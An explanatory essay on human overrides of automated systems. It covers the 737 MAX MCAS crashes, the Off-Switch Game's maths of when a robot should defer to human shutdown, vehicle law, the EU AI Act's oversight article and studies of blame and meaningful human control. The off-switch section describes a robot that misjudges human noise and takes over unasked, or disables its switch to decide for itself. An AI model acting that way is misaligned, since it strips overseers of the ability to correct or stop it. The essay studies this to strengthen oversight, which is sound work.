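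On 29 October 2018, a MAX flown by Lion Air crashed shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian investigation, the left sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right one, most likely because a repair shop had calibrated it wrongly. MCAS used only one sensor at a time, and on that flight it used the left one.

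The pilots could move the stabiliser back with electric trim switches, but MCAS reset when they released a switch and could push the nose down again five seconds later. After the crew retracted the wing flaps for the second time, MCAS pushed the nose down about 25 times in just over six minutes. The captain held the aircraft roughly level by trimming for several seconds after most activations, then handed control to the first officer without explaining that this was necessary. In the last minute, MCAS lowered the stabiliser setting by two units in eight seconds, and the first officer restored a tenth of a unit with the next press of the switch. The first officer eventually pulled on the column with 103 pounds of force, above the regulatory limit of 75, but the aircraft kept descending.

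Pulling back on the control column normally interrupts an automatic nose-down command. Boeing disabled this function while MCAS was active, presumably because a pilot close to a stall may be pulling back when MCAS is meant to act.

The off switch did work on the same aircraft's previous flight, when another crew met the same fault. They took three minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem, then used the cutout switches that disconnect the electric trim, and flew on to Jakarta. But the manuals and training didn't cover MCAS, and the crew left both the continuous stall warning and the cutout procedure out of their log entry, so the next crew had little chance of knowing what had worked.

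Boeing had followed official guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds. It also judged that repeated activations were no worse than a single one, because it expected pilots to trim fully after each. On the first activation, the captain pulled the column within two seconds but used the trim switch only after ten. The bad sensor reading had also triggered a stall warning and messages about conflicting speeds and altitudes, so the pilots had to divide their attention.

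A common way of estimating how safe an override makes a system can understate the risk, because it assumes that the person's failures are independent of the machine's. Suppose a machine makes a dangerous error on one flight in 100,000, and pilots fail to cancel 1% of such errors. If these failures are independent, a disaster happens on one flight in ten million. But if the fault that misleads the machine also confuses the pilots, so that they fail half the time, the figure is one in 200,000.

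The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and ignores a reading that differs from the other by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and the trim switches no longer reset it. Its commands must leave the pilots able to control the nose with the column alone. The FAA required that safety not depend on how quickly pilots respond to a stabiliser failure. Boeing's *737 Updates* adds that pilots can still override MCAS at any time. That override became more effective mainly because the redesign removed much of MCAS's power to counteract the pilots.

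MCAS followed a fixed rule and didn't predict what pilots would do, so some of these remedies won't carry over to a learned model. For example, comparing two sensors can reveal a broken one, but comparing two copies of the same chess network won't reveal that they have misjudged a queen sacrifice, because both will make the same mistake. Two other lessons do carry over. Limiting each action achieves little if the machine can repeat it without limit. An override should also make the machine less likely to take over again, but on the MAX, overriding MCAS reset it so that it could activate again.

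### When a machine gains by deferring

Letting people cancel can also serve the machine's objective, if that objective is to do what they want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this with a robot that is considering an action worth U to a human. The human knows U, but the robot has only an estimate. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and let the human allow or stop it.

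If the human allows the action only when U is positive, then

gain from deferring = expected value of max(U, 0) − max(expected U, 0)

This can't be negative, because the human stops only actions that would have done harm. The robot therefore loses nothing by giving the human the choice, and it strictly gains if it thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose a takeover is worth +10 with probability 0.8, and −20 with probability 0.2 because the person sometimes has a good reason the machine can't see. Taking over without asking is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. Letting a perfectly rational person decide is worth 8 on average, since they cancel all the harmful takeovers.

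Real people sometimes make the wrong choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent this with

probability of allowing the action = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where β measures how noisy the person's choices are. At zero they always choose correctly, and at very high values they might as well toss a coin. For any β in between, mistakes are rarer when more is at stake.

| Noise (β) | Allows a useful takeover | Allows a harmful one | Average result of deferring | Compared with taking over unasked |
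| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 8.0 | +4.0 |
| 5 | 88% | 2% | 7.0 | +3.0 |
| 10 | 73% | 12% | 5.4 | +1.4 |
| 20 | 62% | 27% | 3.9 | −0.1 |
| very high | 50% | 50% | 2.0 | −2.0 |

The machine should therefore defer until β reaches almost 20. If it were certain that the takeover was worth +10, any noise would make deferring the worse choice.

The paper also gives a general formula for a robot whose estimate of U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

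gain from deferring = σ² × (average slope of the human's approval) − |μ| × (chance that the human corrects the robot)

The slope measures how quickly the probability of approval rises as the action gets better. The second term is what the robot would lose if corrections came at random. Deferring to the human is worthwhile when the robot is very unsure and the human's choices depend closely on the action's real value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

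The main objection is that the machine may misjudge how noisy the person is. If β is really 5 but the machine estimates 20, it takes over without asking and loses three points. In the opposite case, it defers to someone choosing at random and loses two. A machine that predicts human errors seems especially prone to the first mistake. It may treat each cancellation as another error, so a chess player who insists on a sound sacrifice appears to have blundered twice. Ryan Carey argued in 2018 that the off-switch result can fail when the machine's model is wrong in ways like this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the problem of wrong models to future work. They also acknowledged that a robot with other ways to learn what the human wants might disable the switch, gather that information and decide for itself.

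Making the machine more uncertain than its evidence warrants would make it more likely to defer, but the paper shows that this also makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. A simpler safeguard is an override that works whatever the machine estimates, like the MAX's cutout switches. The game can then help decide when the machine should ask first. However, the game leaves out the time a person needs to answer, and a driver two seconds from a crash may lose far more than four points while the car waits.

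### What the law requires

Road law mostly gives the driver the last word. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which applies in most of Europe and many other countries but not in the United States, requires drivers to be able to control their vehicles at all times. Under an amendment in force since March 2016, a driver assistance system is compatible with this duty if it meets the UN's technical rules for vehicles or if the driver can override it or switch it off. Because either condition is enough, the convention doesn't by itself guarantee an override.

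UN Regulation 152 lets drivers cancel emergency braking in cars, and UN Regulation 79 lets them override steering assistance. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that can drive themselves in a motorway lane. It lets the driver take back control, but the car may weaken or ignore an input that it detects is about to cause a collision. This resembles the last-second block, although the car was already driving. The exception doesn't give carmakers general permission to ignore a person who is in control.

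Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely with a button or similar procedure. The original Act set August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk uses it lists, such as recruitment, and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The "digital omnibus", a set of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves these dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

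Article 14 matters less than it seems to for the takeovers people are most likely to experience. The Act leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own safety laws, although EU lawmakers must take its requirements into account when they update those laws. An insulin pump with a learned forecasting model could fall under Article 14 directly. Even then, the article fits takeovers poorly, because it is written for an overseer who can judge the machine. But a pump may stop the insulin while its user is asleep, and automatic braking starts because the driver appears not to have noticed the danger.

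### Whom people blame

In experiments published in 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to judge hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Either a human drove and the car could step in, or the car drove and the human could. When a human was driving safely and the car stepped in and caused the crash, people blamed the car more than the human. When the human made a mistake and the car failed to correct it, people blamed the human more.

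If real customers and juries judge the same way, a false takeover will damage a carmaker's reputation more than a missed error. Carmakers would then have a reason to build systems that step in too rarely. But real trials include evidence about design and training that a short hypothetical story leaves out.

The experiments didn't test a driver who cancels a correct takeover. In the closest scenario, a human overruled a self-driving car that was on a safe course, and people blamed the human. They might be more lenient toward a driver whose car had already braked unnecessarily three times that week.

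The second MAX crash, of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killed all 157 people on board and led to an official dispute about whether the pilots had a fair chance to override the system. According to Flightradar24, Ethiopian investigators named the activation of MCAS as the only probable cause. The US National Transportation Safety Board took the unusual step of publishing its own comments because the Ethiopian report had left them out (NTSB, 2022). In comments quoted in Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, the NTSB argued that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures that existed at the time. It also said it was misleading to find that crews lacked documentation, because Boeing had sent all operators information about MCAS four months before the crash. Aviation Week notes that regulators had ordered airlines to give pilots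 specific instructions, but not formal training.

Both sides could be right, since a workable procedure may still demand too much of a crew dealing with several alarms at once. KNKT listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, including the design, the certification, the sensor repair, the missing log details and the crew's handling of the emergency. An override can shift blame to the person who didn't use it, even if they had little chance to. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies automation and society, calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs an impact.

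### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a stricter test in 2018. For a system to be under meaningful human control, it must respond to the relevant people's reasons for acting (tracking), and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who can properly take responsibility for them (tracing). MCAS failed the first condition on the Lion Air flight because it kept pushing the nose down when the pilots clearly wanted to climb. The outcome is hard to trace to the pilots, since nobody had told them the system existed. The people who designed and approved it are better candidates for responsibility.

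George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, tried to measure such control in a driving simulator. They studied people correcting a machine, so their work bears on overrides more than on takeovers. Each of the 24 participants drove eight times in a car that steered itself past slower traffic. On every drive, the car would have hit a motorcyclist if the participant hadn't stepped in, and it gave no warning. In half the drives, the person and the machine steered together. In the other half, the machine stopped steering when the person applied more than a small force to the wheel, and began to take the steering back about a second after the force dropped.

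Participants reacted faster and kept a greater margin from the motorcyclist when they shared the steering with the machine. The researchers also tested 15 predictions about how measurements such as reaction time would relate to participants' ratings, and confirmed only one: the more the person and the machine pulled against each other, the less the person felt that the car understood their intentions. Contrary to another prediction, slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control. Neither how often participants stepped in nor how far they departed from the machine's path predicted how responsible they felt.

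In written answers, some participants said that an easy override increased their sense of control. One participant felt less responsible when the wheel forced them into a move, and also when the car could have finished the manoeuvre without them. This suggests that a weak or unnecessary override might leave a driver legally responsible without feeling responsible. However, these are individual comments from young people at one university, and George and colleagues present the results as a trial of their method, not as general findings.

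The ratings can't establish that a car meets the tracking condition. This car followed a recorded path regardless of anyone's intentions, but participants still felt more understood when it resisted them less.

According to Herrmann, the design must make clear when an intervention starts and ends, and must let people reach the controls quickly, end the intervention quickly and, where necessary, undo its effects. Herrmann ranks interventions in six levels by the mental effort they need. The lowest is a pause, and higher levels include taking detailed control for a while, changing a threshold, experimenting with a setting, and adjusting several connected systems at once. During emergency braking, a driver can realistically only cancel, so any change to a threshold has to come before or after the drive. Herrmann derived the levels from a theory of how people plan their actions and hasn't tested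 them, partly because no complete interface of this kind exists yet.

The proposal also requires the system to record interventions, so that people can review them and change settings that keep causing the same problem. One driver who cancels the braking at a motorway junction may have been careless, but if 40 of 50 drivers cancel it there and none crashes, the setting is probably wrong for that junction. On the MAX, an automatic record of the cutout switches, delivered to the next crew before take-off, would have given them the information missing from the handwritten log.
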